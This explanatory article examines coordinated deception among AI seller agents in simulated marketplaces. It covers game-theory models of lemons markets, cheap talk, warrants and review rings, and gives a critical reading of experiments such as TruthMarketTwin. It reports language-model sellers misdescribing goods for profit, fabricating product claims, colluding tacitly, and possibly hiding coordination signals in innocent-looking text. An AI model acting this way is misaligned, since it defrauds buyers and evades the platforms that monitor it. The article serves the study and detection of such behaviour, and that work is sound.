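# Coordinated deception among interacting AI agents

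## What counts as coordinated deception among AI agents

Coordinated deception among AI agents is deception by several agents whose claims depend on one another through agreement, copying or common control. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions towards a goal over many steps, such as listing goods, sending messages and making payments. Many examples come from online marketplaces, because a seller there can profit from a false claim and can coordinate it with other sellers.

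### What agents do on a marketplace

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which some agents shop for consumers and others sell for businesses. Agents can search, send text messages, propose orders, pay and fetch new messages. At first, the shopping agents do not know which business can fill an order or at what price, and the selling agents do not know the customer's budget or tastes, so they find out by talking to each other.

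Agents have also traded real belongings. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bargained on behalf of 69 employees for one week and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, without a human approving any of them. *FaMA* (2025) proposed an assistant for Facebook Marketplace that manages a seller's listings and answers many buyers at once. Kinchlow (2026), in *Meta AI Shares Seller's Address*, reported on a seller who said his Meta agent gave out his pickup address and arranged a sale, so a buyer turned up at his home unexpectedly.

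A buyer depends on such an agent's description of the goods, because the seller knows whether a phone charger is any good and the buyer finds out only after paying. Economists call this information asymmetry. George Akerlof's classic 1970 paper on the market for "lemons" explained how it damages a market. Buyers who can't tell good products from bad ones stop paying the price of a good one, so the good products disappear.

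Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, put language-model agents into a market of this kind, with ten sellers, ten buyers and ten rounds of trade. Each seller chooses its product's true quality and, separately, the quality it advertises. Buyers see the advertised quality, the price and the seller's ratings. A high-quality product costs $4 to make and sells for $8, and a low-quality one costs $2 and sells for $3. A seller that advertises a low-quality product as high-quality (a misdescribed listing) therefore makes $6 instead of the $4 it would make on an honest high-quality sale, and the buyer pays $8 for a product worth $4.

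Some claims are hard to check even after the sale. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, give "organic" and "clinically tested" as examples of claims a merchant agent might invent. The platform in their simulated market sees only complaints and never learns the truth about a product. Having an AI agent do the shopping does not remove the problem. According to CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store*, AI bots are accidentally steering shoppers towards shops that scammers created with AI.

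The usual remedy is a reputation system, in which later buyers rely on public ratings from past buyers. In the market that Lei and colleagues built, a buyer gives a thumbs-up if the product is at least as good as advertised and a thumbs-down if it is not, and everyone sees each seller's running totals. Ratings can appear some rounds late, so a new seller, or one that has just started to cheat, can go for a while without consequences. Satisfied buyers also sometimes give a thumbs-down by mistake. Some markets add a warrant, which is money that a seller stakes on a claim and loses to the buyer if the claim proves false.

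Ratings also attach to an account, not to the person behind it. Lei and colleagues let sellers re-enter the market with a clean record. A party can also run several seemingly independent accounts at once, known as Sybil identities. These accounts can rate one another, or repeat the same claim until a buyer who compares sellers takes the repetition for confirmation.

### Defining deception by behaviour

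Deception here means a false or misleading claim that serves the agent making it, judged by what that agent said and did. Lei and colleagues apply a narrow version, in which a seller deceives when it advertises high quality and delivers low quality. The definition excludes false claims that don't serve the agent. For example, one agent in Project Deal, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, falsely said it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person chatting online, and the claim brought no obvious advantage to anybody.

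This definition does not refer to intent, and neither does the one in *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023). Park and colleagues look for false beliefs that a system produces systematically, in a way that promotes some outcome of its training or functioning. They do not require the system to have the goal of producing these beliefs. They consider it controversial whether today's systems have beliefs and goals at all, although they think there are good arguments that some may.

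Researchers have practical reasons for this caution. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) points out that deception in the full sense requires both a misleading statement and a private, accurate picture of the facts, and advises care with the word where an experiment cannot establish both. The private picture is hard to establish in a language model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes model beliefs as unstable and far more dependent on context than those of people or animals, and notes that models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A seller agent may therefore have no stable belief about the charger it is selling.

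A purely behavioural test can attribute deception to a system that has no strategy to deceive. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) gives the example of a program that flips two coins, one to decide whether it trades on inside information and the other to decide whether it admits to having done so. A quarter of the time it trades and denies it. Anyone who looks only at the outcome will call that deceit, but the program did not select the denial for its effect on the listener. In his second example, a person reads out a misleading script. The listener is deceived, but the strategy came from whoever wrote the script. Shkolnikov concludes that a behavioural definition helps to classify risks but is too coarse to explain why a model produced a falsehood.

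He is probably right, but we can judge whether sellers coordinate despite the coarseness. A buyer who overpays for a bad charger loses the same $4 whatever went on inside the seller. Researchers can also rule out random lying without any theory of mind by changing the consequences of a lie, since random lies would be equally common either way. Yang and colleagues compared merchant agents whose fabrications lowered their ratings with merchants whose ratings stayed high regardless. The penalised merchants, which also received a short prompt to reconsider after each fall in their score, fabricated far less. A placebo prompt with the same timing did not account for the difference.

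### Ten sellers and one charger

A marketplace might find that ten seller agents are all advertising the same poor charger as high-quality. The listings look alike, and so do the buyers' losses, but they could have come about in at least four ways.

The sellers may have agreed on the claim over a seller channel, a message stream that sellers can read and buyers cannot. Or one of them may have tried the false listing, found that it sold, and told the others, who copied it. This is tactic sharing, which requires no promise from anyone. Each seller may also have come up with the claim independently, since all ten face the same prices and may even run on the same model. Or the ten accounts may be Sybil identities controlled by one party.

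Agents coordinate when what one does depends on what another does or communicates, or on a controller they share, beyond what similar circumstances would explain. Coordination therefore includes agreement, tactic sharing and common control. Ten sellers who cheat independently commit ten separate deceptions, however large the total harm.

| What happened | Messages | Order of adoption | With the seller channel closed | Ownership records |
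|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sellers agreed | Proposals and acceptances before the listings change | Close together, after the exchange | The shared claim should weaken or never form | Different owners |
| One told the others that it worked | A report of success, with no promise needed | One seller first, the rest after reading the report | Adoption should slow, unless sellers copy from public listings | Different owners |
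| Each reached it alone | Nothing that affects the claim | Unrelated to what others did, though a common event can bunch the dates | Little change | Different owners, perhaps one model |
| One party controls all ten | Possibly none | Any order the controller likes | Little change | One owner |

Messages are the most direct evidence, but they are easy to misread. Talk between sellers is usually cheap talk, which is free to send and binds nobody, so a seller may break a promise or announce something it was going to do anyway. Lei and colleagues have specified an experiment that compares what sellers announce with what they then list. Before listing, each seller either stays silent or tells the others that it will be truthful, that it will deceive, or that it will sell good products as poor ones to earn ratings. The collusion index is the rate at which both sellers in a pair deceive after both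 announced deception, minus the rate at which both sellers deceive across all pairs.

Suppose all ten sellers announce deception and carry it out in half of the rounds, and announce honesty and keep to it in the other half. Pairs that announced deception then deceived together every time, while pairs in general did so half the time, so the index is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If all ten deceive in every round, the index is 1 − 1 = 0, even if they agreed to do so. A positive score is also ambiguous, because sellers reacting separately to the same event might just be reporting their plans. A message log without announced deception is weak evidence that agents aren't coordinating, since they can hide signals in innocent-looking text.

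The order in which sellers adopt a tactic helps show whether they learned it from one another when it matches their exposure to earlier sellers' messages. If one seller starts on Monday and the others follow on Wednesday, the others may have learned from the first or may just have been slower to notice the same opportunity. Comparing sellers who had read the first seller's message with those who had not helps distinguish these explanations.

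A stronger test, where possible, is to run the same market without communication between sellers. When Lei and colleagues did this, with ratings only, an average of about 46 out of 357 transactions per run, or roughly one in eight, still involved misdescribed products. Sellers clearly don't need to exchange messages for many of them to cheat. Every agent in that study ran on GPT-4o, so the shared model could explain part of the similarity in their behaviour. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because Yang and colleagues found that merchants on several different models invented attributes in 63 to 80 percent of listings under competitive pressure, despite an instruction to be honest. That points to the incentive as a cause, but each merchant could read its rivals' current listings, so they may also have copied one another.

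Ownership records can establish whether agents are under common control if the platform can trace who collects the money. But agents that share a model can have different owners. In the run of Project Deal that led to real exchanges, 69 people had agents on the same Claude model. A harder case would be ten independent shops that rent their selling agent from one vendor. If the vendor instructs the agent to exaggerate, the shops are like a person reading from a script, and the vendor is in effect the common controller. If the vendor gives no instruction about exaggerating, the ten agents are acting in parallel. A real case can also include two accounts under one owner, three sellers that copied them, and five that worked out the tactic for themselves.

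### Price fixing and shared error

Suppose instead that the ten sellers have good chargers, describe them accurately, and agree to charge $10 where competition would have given $8. Each buyer pays $2 too much, although no listing is false. This is collusion, meaning cooperation between agents that harms a third party and is concealed from it. Price fixing is only one form. Sellers can also reach the higher price without exchanging messages, by watching and matching one another's prices, which is called tacit collusion. In *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets*, Ghaemi distinguishes tacit coordination from explicit agreements in ordinary language and from covert ones in coded text. He also stresses that antitrust law relies on showing intent and agreement, which are hard to prove for autonomous agents.

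Price fixing becomes deception when the sellers tell a buyer that they set their prices independently. An experiment in which agents fix prices without making such a claim shows that they can coordinate, but not whether they would lie together. Lei and colleagues ruled out price fixing by having the platform set all prices, so their sellers could gain only by misdescribing quality.

Shared error can also look like coordinated deception. If the factory sends all ten sellers a specification sheet that wrongly rates the charger as high-quality, they may all post false listings and profit, even though none had information that contradicted its claim. Any workable test for deception should require that an agent had such information, which researchers can check from its inputs without settling what it believes. Language models make shared error more likely, because a model can reproduce a misconception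 from its training data, as Shkolnikov notes, and ten copies of one model may well reproduce the same one.

Experiments differ in how well they rule out honest error. In Lei and colleagues' market, the seller picks the true quality itself, so it cannot be misinformed about that quality. The merchants that Yang and colleagues studied see only some of a product's true attributes. Any attribute they add that the product lacks counts as fabrication, even if it was a bad guess, so part of the 63 to 80 percent may be careless invention rather than contradiction of a known fact.

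### Kinds of evidence

Game theory provides a benchmark for agents' behavior by deriving what profit-seeking sellers would do under given prices and rules. Simulated markets come closest to filling every column of the table above, because the experimenter knows the true quality, keeps the messages and can block communication. However, their stakes are artificial and their samples are small. Lei and colleagues ran each condition five times and treat their results as directional. Incidents and fraud cases involve real losses, but nobody can rerun them with the sellers unable to communicate. Detection work on live marketplaces has to start from traces such as linked accounts and ratings that move together. These traces can expose a ring, a set of accounts that work together to deceive users, but may not show whether its members agreed to do so or have a single owner.

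## What theory predicts when sellers can talk to each other

### False listings and the market for lemons

The standard example in Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) is the used car. Owners of sound cars won't sell at the price of an average car, so the average car on sale gets worse and buyers offer even less. In the extreme case, only bad cars ("lemons") remain on sale, even though buyers would pay a fair price for a sound car and its owner would accept it.

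The market that Lei and colleagues built has the same problem, except that the platform fixes the prices. A suspicious buyer can't offer less for a doubtful charger and must either pay $8 or not buy it. A high-quality charger is worth $12 to the buyer and a low-quality one $4. The buyer breaks even when half of the chargers advertised as high-quality really are, because ½ × 12 + ½ × 4 = 8. If the share falls below half, a careful buyer stops buying anything advertised as high-quality, including the honest listings.

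A seller can combine true and advertised quality in four ways. It has $18 to spend on production each round, enough for four high-quality chargers (with $2 left over) or nine low-quality ones.

| True quality | Advertised quality | Seller's profit per sale | Buyer's gain per sale | Seller's profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | $4 | $4 | $16 |
| Low | Low | $1 | $1 | $9 |
| Low | High | $6 | −$4 | $54 |
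| High | Low | −$1 | $9 | −$4 |

Selling bad chargers as good ones earns more per sale, and because bad chargers are cheap to make, the seller also has more than twice as many to sell. Selling good chargers as bad ones loses money, so it makes sense only to build up good ratings that the seller can exploit later.

### Messages when everything sells

Lei and colleagues first work out what rational sellers would do if buyers purchased everything on offer. In that case, a seller's profit depends only on its own listings. Misdescribing earns the most whatever the other nine sellers do, so it is a dominant strategy. Ratings don't change this, since a badly rated seller still sells out.

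Suppose one seller announces in the seller channel that it will be honest this round. The announcement changes nobody's profit. The other sellers have no reason to believe it, and even if they did, they would have no reason to change their listings. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 paper on strategic communication, a founding work on cheap talk, shows that messages that don't directly affect payoffs can carry information only when the sender's and listener's interests overlap enough for the sender to gain from being understood. In this market, no seller's profit depends on what the others choose. Lei and colleagues conclude that the messages should carry no information about the listings that follow. An agreement could not raise profits either, because ten sellers trying to maximise their joint profit would make the same choices as each would alone.

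The theory predicts that all ten sellers in such a market will misdescribe their chargers from the first round onwards, so if they all do, this is no evidence that they conspired. The GPT-4o sellers in the simulation misdescribed far less than predicted, so self-interest under these assumptions does not fully explain their behaviour.

The assumption that everything sells also fails if all the sellers behave as it predicts. Ten sellers who each misdescribe nine chargers put 90 on the market at $8. Each of the ten buyers has $60 and can buy seven, so 20 chargers go unsold. (Lei and colleagues say that supply can never be worth more than $270, but they value the 90 chargers at the honest price of $3.) Demand is now scarce, so each seller's profit depends on what the others do.

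If buyers pick at random, each seller sells seven of its nine chargers on average and earns 7 × $8 − $18 = $38. If all ten agreed to make only seven, each would sell them all and earn $42. But a seller that secretly made nine while the others kept to seven would sell 8.75 on average and earn $52. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because all the sellers would gain if they all kept the agreement, but each has a reason to break it and loses sales when others do.

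### A reputation that sellers share

Demand is much lower if buyers think ahead. A buyer who expects every $8 charger to be bad expects to lose $4 on it and won't buy. The sellers then resort to selling low-quality chargers honestly and make $9 a round each, which is Akerlof's lemons outcome. If they had all sold good chargers and buyers had believed them, each seller would have made $16 and each buyer would have gained $4 per charger instead of $1.

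Sellers who share a reputation in this way can gain by agreeing on restraint. Such an agreement would be coordination but not deception or collusion, because it would leave buyers better off. It would also be fragile, because a single seller that cheats makes $54 as long as buyers trust the market. Once buyers have lost that trust, a seller that still makes four good chargers can't sell them and loses the $16 they cost.

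Individual ratings weaken this dilemma because they give each seller its own record to protect. The dilemma remains for new sellers without ratings, and for claims such as "organic" that buyers judge by their past experience with other shops. Where buyers judge sellers as a group, letting sellers talk to each other could reduce deception as easily as increase it.

### Staking money on a claim

A warrant lets a seller make its honesty believable without depending on other sellers. In Lei and colleagues' version, the seller stakes $8 on its claim that a charger is high quality. A buyer who receives a bad charger can pay $1 to challenge the claim, and collects the $8 if the challenge succeeds.

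Let p be the probability that someone successfully challenges a false claim. A misdescribed charger with a warrant earns the seller 6 − 8p on average, compared with 4 for an honest high-quality one, so deception earns less than honesty when p is greater than 1/4. In general, the threshold is the money a seller saves by making the bad product (here 2) divided by the stake (here 8).

A buyer who thinks a claim is false with probability m expects to gain 8m − 1 dollars by challenging it, so a challenge is worthwhile whenever m is above 1/8. In this market, buyers see the true quality after the purchase, so a cheated buyer is certain to gain $7 by challenging. Rational buyers would therefore challenge every false claim, and the seller would lose $2 on each.

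The 1/4 threshold compares deceptive and honest sales charger for charger, and it changes with the seller's other options. If the stakes don't come out of the $18 budget, a deceiver can list nine chargers for every four that an honest high-quality seller lists. Deception then pays less only when 9 × (6 − 8p) < 16, which requires p to be above about 0.53. A seller that can only make bad chargers earns $1 per honest sale, so p must be above 5/8 for deception to be less profitable. *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which a deceiver should lose money. With a stake of $8, p must be above 3/4 to meet it.

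A bigger weakness is that warrants are voluntary. A seller can misdescribe a charger without a warrant and keep the full $6 if somebody buys it. Lei and colleagues show that warrants can sustain honesty if buyers refuse any high-quality claim that lacks one. Honest sellers then attach warrants because they get their stake back. Deceivers can't profitably do the same, so buyers are right to distrust high-quality claims without warrants. Each seller then makes $16 a round instead of the $9 of the lemons outcome, again provided that the stakes don't use up the production budget.

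There is some evidence that people favour warranted listings. *Truth Warrants* reports an experiment with 250 participants in which buyers dealt with computer-run sellers for seven rounds. Warranted products sold better and made their first sale more than three rounds sooner. However, a perfect judge settled every challenge, whereas the jury of users that the paper proposes for real platforms would make mistakes.

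### When an agreement holds

Sellers can also keep an agreement without warrants if breaking it would cost them enough later. Suppose each seller makes $10 a round while everyone keeps the agreement. A seller that breaks it makes $15 in that round and then $4 in every later round, because the sellers go back to competing.

Whether it pays to break the agreement depends on how much the seller values future profit. Let a dollar in the next round be worth δ dollars now, where δ is between 0 and 1. Economists call δ the discount factor. It is low for an impatient seller, and also for one that expects trade to stop soon. If trade has no fixed end, keeping the agreement is worth

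10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10 / (1 − δ),

and breaking it is worth

15 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 15 + 4δ / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that keeping the agreement is at least as good when 10 ≥ 15(1 − δ) + 4δ, or δ ≥ 5/11, which is about 0.45. The same steps with any other profits give the general condition:

δ ≥ (deviation profit − agreement profit) / (deviation profit − competitive profit)

An agreement to be honest is much harder to keep than this. In the charger market, a seller makes $16 a round by keeping it, $54 in the round it breaks it, and $9 a round once buyers have stopped trusting all the sellers. The agreement therefore holds only if the discount factor δ is at least 38/45, or about 0.84. Slow detection makes any agreement harder to keep. If the seller in the first example could cheat for two rounds before anyone noticed, δ² would have to be at least 5/11, so δ would have to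 be at least about 0.67.

Meeting the condition doesn't mean that sellers will reach an agreement. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome between full competition and full collusion, so they still need a way to settle on one. Messages can help them do that even when the messages aren't binding. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) points out that the theorem is also hard to apply to language models, because nobody clearly understands how these models discount future profits, and their patience may depend on the prompt as well as the model.

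The prediction changes completely when sellers know which round is the last. They have no future business to protect in that round, so they all break the agreement. In the round before, they know the agreement is about to end anyway, so they break it then too. This reasoning, called backward induction, continues back to the first round. It applies whenever a single round played on its own has only one stable outcome. Lei and colleagues tell their sellers that the market will last ten rounds, so the theory predicts that no agreement will survive, however much the sellers talk.

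### What people do when they can talk

People collude more than this theory predicts. In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012), 168 students played firms in markets of two, four, six or eight. Each firm chose a price from 0 to 100 and had no production costs. The 300 simulated customers all bought from the cheapest firm, and firms that tied for cheapest split the sales. Competition should therefore push the price almost to zero. In most markets, the students first played without communicating, then with one minute of typed chat before each round.

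| Firms in the market | Average price without chat | Average price with chat | Discount factor needed to collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 0.875 |

Prices rose in all 24 of these markets once the firms could chat, although nothing they wrote was binding. In 14 of them, every firm charged the full 100 in the first round with chat.

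The students in this experiment didn't know which round would be the last, because after round 20 the game continued each time with a probability of 5/6. The experiment therefore isn't quite a test of whether people keep up collusion where backward induction rules it out, though Lei and colleagues cite it as evidence that they do. The relevant predictions are in the last column of the table, which follows from the condition above. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole market for one round, a firm that colludes gets 1/n of it, and a competing firm gets nothing, so collusion requires a discount factor of at least (n − 1)/n. A continuation probability of 5/6, or 0.83, is enough for two or four firms and just enough for six.

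In theory, collusion among eight firms should have failed even if they could exchange free messages. With chat, however, their average price was 55 instead of 1. The price drifted down over time and averaged about 39 in the last five rounds, which partly supports the theory.

The chat logs help explain why. The students used the chat to agree on a price, and sometimes to take turns being the cheapest. They also used it to reconcile after a firm undercut the others. In 21 cases, all firms had charged 100 and then at least one charged 99. In ten of these, the price stayed at 99 or above in the next round, sometimes after an apology. Threats were rare, whereas in the theory the threat of punishment holds an agreement together. In one market of eight, the firms kept the price at 100 for twelve rounds until one began to undercut. The others threatened it and forgave it, more firms began to undercut,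 and by the time anyone carried out the threat, the agreement could not be saved.

The content of the messages also matters. *Communication and Market Sharing* (Freitag, Roux and Thöni, 2020) compared hard information, which rivals can verify, with soft information, which they cannot. Prices rose only slightly with hard information but substantially with soft information, which theorists call cheap talk. In the experiment in *Choosing between explicit cartel formation and tacit collusion*, firms talked about price fixing less explicitly when they faced sanctions, and prices were lower when the talk was less explicit. If AI sellers behave similarly, monitoring their messages might weaken an agreement even if they keep talking in vaguer terms.

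Talking can affect sellers' prices even after it stops. Fonseca and Normann let some markets of four firms chat and then took the chat away. The average price afterwards was 67, compared with 6 in markets of four that had not yet talked. If someone tests for coordination by closing a channel that sellers have already used, the sellers' agreement may survive, and the lack of any change would wrongly suggest that they were acting independently. A market in which the channel was never open is a safer comparison.

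Talking can also help sellers more where it is harder to collude without it. Chat raised the price by 75 in markets of four firms but by only 43 in markets of two, because two firms already kept prices fairly high without talking. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) argue in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* that firms have less reason to form a cartel when tacit collusion already works. An investigator who looks for secret messages only in the markets with the fewest sellers may therefore miss messages in markets with more sellers.

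In these experiments, students fixed prices without having to lie to customers. The results show that free messages can help a group of people cooperate, which makes it plausible that they could do the same for language models trained on human text. Lin and colleagues note that economists attribute people's unexpected cooperation to behavioural biases, and that earlier work has found such biases in language models too. This evidence is suggestive at best, since a model could share these biases and still be unlikely to keep a promise to a rival.

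### When lying together pays more than lying alone

A seller benefits from other sellers' lies when buyers check one source against another, but gains nothing from them in the charger market where everything sells.

In an example with invented numbers, a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that a charger is good. Honest reviewers praise good chargers 80% of the time and bad ones 20% of the time, so an honest reviewer is four times as likely to praise a good charger as a bad one. By Bayes' rule, the buyer should multiply the odds that the charger is good by four for each independent, honest review that praises it. Three such reviews turn odds of 1 to 1 into 64 to 1, or a 98.5% chance that the charger is good.

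If the second and third reviews are copies of the first, the buyer has in effect seen only one report, so the odds that the charger is good are 4 to 1, an 80% chance. If all three reviews come from a ring that praises everything, they are equally likely whether the charger is good or bad, so the chance stays at 50%. The buyer sees three favourable reviews in each case. A ring profits when the buyer mistakes its reviews for independent ones and puts the chance at 98.5% instead of 50%.

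Now suppose the charger is bad, and the buyer orders one only if all three reviewers praise it. The seller makes chargers to order, so it earns $6 if the buyer orders one and nothing if not.

| Reviewers who always praise | Chance that all three praise the bad charger | Seller's expected profit before paying them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | $0.05 |
| 1 | 4% | $0.24 |
| 2 | 20% | $1.20 |
| 3 | 100% | $6.00 |

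If each reviewer asks $1 to lie, hiring one or two of them loses money, because an honest reviewer will probably expose the charger. Hiring all three costs $3 and brings in $6. The lies are worth more together than separately, so a seller whose buyer cross-checks has a reason to organise a group. A party that controls three Sybil identities gets the same result without paying or persuading anyone.

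Cross-checking can also create a situation where each seller does best by matching the rest, so sellers who can talk can easily coordinate. Suppose all ten sellers offer the same bad charger from the same factory, and buyers compare the listings. If nine sellers describe it as low-quality, nobody believes the tenth when it claims otherwise, so it does better to be honest and make $1 a sale. If nine describe it as high-quality and buyers take their agreement as confirmation, the tenth makes $6 by joining them and only $1 by telling the truth.

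This makes joint lying more stable than price fixing. A member of a price-fixing cartel is always tempted to undercut the others, but a seller in this group would only lose money by making a different claim. The sellers don't need threats or patience to keep lying together, and they can do so even when they know which round is the last. They only have to agree on a claim, and a single message might be enough for that. According to Fonseca and Normann, economists broadly agree that cheap talk helps when players want to match each other, but dispute its effect in dilemmas such as price fixing. A seller channel should therefore increase deception most in markets where buyers compare sources.

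Suspicion limits what a ring can gain. If the buyer in the review example thinks there is even a 10% chance that the three reviews come from a ring, three favourable reviews mean an 84% chance that the charger is good instead of 98.5%, which makes them worth little more than one review from a trusted reviewer. The suspicion also hurts honest reviewers, because buyers discount their praise.

A warrant avoids the problem as long as the outcome of a challenge depends on the charger itself and not on what other people say about it. If a jury of users decided challenges and members of the ring could sit on it, the problem would return. If they blocked four out of five justified challenges, p could be at most 0.2, and a misdescribed charger with a warrant would earn at least $6 − $8 × 0.2 = $4.40, more than the $4 from an accurately described one.

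## Simulated marketplaces where AI sellers can misdescribe goods

Lei and colleagues simulated a market, TruthMarketTwin, using OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. When ratings were the only check on sellers, they misdescribed about one product in eight, far fewer than theory predicts.

### How often the sellers cheated

The figures below are averages over five runs of ten rounds each.

| Per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
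|---|---|---|
| Products sold | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| High-quality, described accurately | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Low-quality, described accurately | 95.2 | 83.0 |
| Low-quality, sold as high-quality | 45.8 (12.8%) | 14.0 (3.0%) |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

The number of misdescribed products varied widely between runs. With ratings alone, its standard deviation was 21.5.

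Buyers still had good reason to trade, because more than 80% of the products advertised as high-quality really were, and a buyer needs only 50% to break even. Buyers gained an average of $2.60 from each of these purchases, so the market was far from the collapse that Akerlof described.

The sellers, however, gave up a lot of profit. If all ten had misdescribed nine products in every round, they would have earned about $3,800 per run between them, three times what they actually made, even with some products left unsold.

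This restraint may have reflected self-interest rather than honesty. Lei and colleagues told the sellers that buyers had limited budgets and might not buy everything, and that a better rating could attract more buyers. A seller that relied on this information had a reason to protect its rating, even though every listed product actually sold regardless of the seller's rating.

The instructions also made lying an obvious option. They made profit the seller's only objective, allowed the seller to advertise any quality regardless of the real one, and included the profit from selling a low-quality product as high-quality as a worked example. Lei and colleagues say that the sellers exploited the market autonomously, because nobody told them to deceive. But the instructions had already given the sellers the idea, so the results can't show how often an ordinary shop's agent would come up with it.

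The 12.8% figure is uncertain. In a separate table for the ratings-only market, Lei and colleagues report that sellers listed 131.6 misdescribed products per run, or 26.2% of all listings. Since every listed product sold, this count should match the 45.8 in the table above. The two counts may come from different batches of runs, in which case the rate of deception can double from one batch to the next.

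### What sellers said they would do

Lei and colleagues also interviewed the sellers during the ratings-only runs, asking each one five questions every round, each with two possible answers. They kept the answers out of the sellers' memory so that they would not affect later choices. When asked about "exit strategy", meaning a plan to cheat just before leaving the market, sellers chose the exploitative answer 100% of the time.

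That figure comes from a hypothetical question. The seller had to imagine that this was the final round, after which its reputation would disappear, and choose between switching to low quality to maximise profit and remaining honest. The answers show how GPT-4o responds to this choice when instructed to care only about profit, but they don't show that any seller had planned to switch.

The simulation also had a real final round, and the sellers knew when it would come. From the second round through the last, they made an average of only 10 to 13 low-quality products per round, compared with the 90 they would have made if all ten had switched entirely. They also made at least 13 high-quality products in each round. One seller can afford only four of these, so on average at least three sellers were still making them in the final round, when all ten had said they would switch.

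Lei and colleagues find that sellers considered deception more in their written reasoning in rounds 8 to 10. The number of low-quality products did not rise in those rounds, but sellers may have misdescribed a larger share of them.

The other four questions drew exploitative answers between 16% and 63% of the time, and their wording probably affected the results. The 16% came from the only question that required the seller to say it planned to act "dishonestly". The 63% came from a question that told the seller it had many negative reviews because of past fraud, whether or not this was true, and asked if it wanted to start again with a clean record. Another question asked if the seller would cut its prices to build a reputation, which the market does not allow. The sellers' actions are better evidence. They restarted with a clean record 10.6 times per run, out of at most 100 opportunities.

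### What changed with warrants

When sellers could stake money on their claims, misdescribed sales fell by more than two thirds, and both buyers and sellers earned more. But it is unclear whether any seller lost a stake. Sellers made $84 from the 14 misdescribed products, or $6 per product, which is what they earn when no challenge succeeds. The buyers' total gain is also too small to include any compensation.

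There are three possible explanations. Sellers may have left the warrant off the products they misdescribed, buyers may have failed to challenge, or the published figures may omit the penalties. In the first two cases, the sellers responded to a penalty they had read about but never paid. The first case would also mean that buyers accepted high-quality claims without a warrant, which in theory they should refuse. A count of the warranted listings among the 14 would help show which explanation is right.

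Buyers purchased every listed product with or without warrants, so sales can only have risen because sellers made more. Sellers spent 92% of their production budget when warrants were available, compared with about 64% with ratings alone. The extra production also explains their higher profits, since they earned less per dollar spent on production with warrants ($0.98) than with ratings alone ($1.08). Lei and colleagues instead suggest that sales rose because buyers saw warrants as a sign of credibility.

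Lei and colleagues also argue that warrants changed how the sellers reasoned. Using a program that groups texts by topic, they found that sellers with ratings alone wrote mostly about repairing their reputations, while sellers who also had warrants wrote more about product quality and truthful advertising. But the sellers with warrants had also received instructions that explained the warrants and the penalty for false claims, so they might have written about these subjects anyway.

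An earlier experiment supports the main result. *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) tested staked claims with 250 human participants over about 5,000 rounds of product sales. According to Lei and colleagues, language-model sellers deceived human buyers when ratings were the only check on them, and warrants reduced the deception while raising honest sellers' profits. Neither account mentions a channel between the sellers, so the deception counts as individual, not coordinated.

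This confirmation is not fully independent, because Mehta also co-wrote TruthMarketTwin. The same four researchers also reported the experiment in which 250 people bought from computer-run sellers and warranted products sold sooner, and it may well be the same experiment.

### Did talking spread deception?

Opening a seller channel should increase deception if dishonest sellers teach or encourage others. Lei and colleagues opened one in a further set of runs and planted an alarming message in it at the start. One version warned that platform costs now took 50 to 65% of most sellers' revenue, another that competitors had cut prices by 18 to 25%, and the third that a loan payment of $8,400 was due in a week, with only $2,100 in the account.

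| Planted message | Misdescribed sales, ratings only | Misdescribed sales, with warrants |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 45.8 of 357.0 | 14.0 of 461.6 |
| Higher platform costs | 7.4 of 481.2 | 0 of 446.2 |
| Price war | 9.8 of 479.4 | 8.0 of 526.2 |
| Loan payment due | 9.6 of 444.0 | 1.0 of 453.6 |

With ratings alone, deception fell instead, and sellers misdescribed only about 2% of the products they sold, whichever message they received. The differences in results between the three messages are well within the variation between runs. The drop from the baseline is about three and a half times its standard error (how much such a difference would typically vary by chance), so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone, even with five runs per condition.

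Lei and colleagues introduced the channel and the planted message together, so this result does not show that talking made the sellers more honest. The bad news in the message might have made sellers cautious, or the sellers might have urged each other to protect their ratings. Testing these explanations separately would require some runs with an open channel and no planted message, and others in which sellers received the message but could not talk.

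It is unclear whether sellers in the baseline could communicate. Lei and colleagues say in the main text and in the caption of their results table that they did not, but in an appendix they describe the same results as coming from a market "with seller communication active". If the appendix is right, only the planted message changed between conditions, and the baseline rate of one in eight does not show what sellers do when they cannot communicate.

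The unexplained count of 131.6 misdescribed listings further weakens the comparison. It differs by 86 from the baseline figure for what should be the same market. Whatever caused that difference could also have caused the apparent effect of the channel and message, which is less than 40.

The planted messages also had no basis in the simulation, where sellers paid no fees, owed no loans and could not change their prices. Lei and colleagues suggest that warrants worked poorly after the price-war message because price wars squeeze profit margins. No margins changed in the simulation, so at most the sellers were responding to the idea of a squeeze. With so few runs, the poor result could also be due to chance.

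The sellers' messages to each other would reveal more than any of these counts, because they could show whether sellers shared tactics. Lei and colleagues analyse the sellers' listings, sales and private reasoning, but not these messages.

### A planned test of announced tactics

The experiment in which sellers announce their tactics before listing would be a more direct test, but Lei and colleagues give only its protocol and predictions, without results. Sellers keep one another's announcements in memory, and the researchers classify what each seller then does by where it spends most of its production budget.

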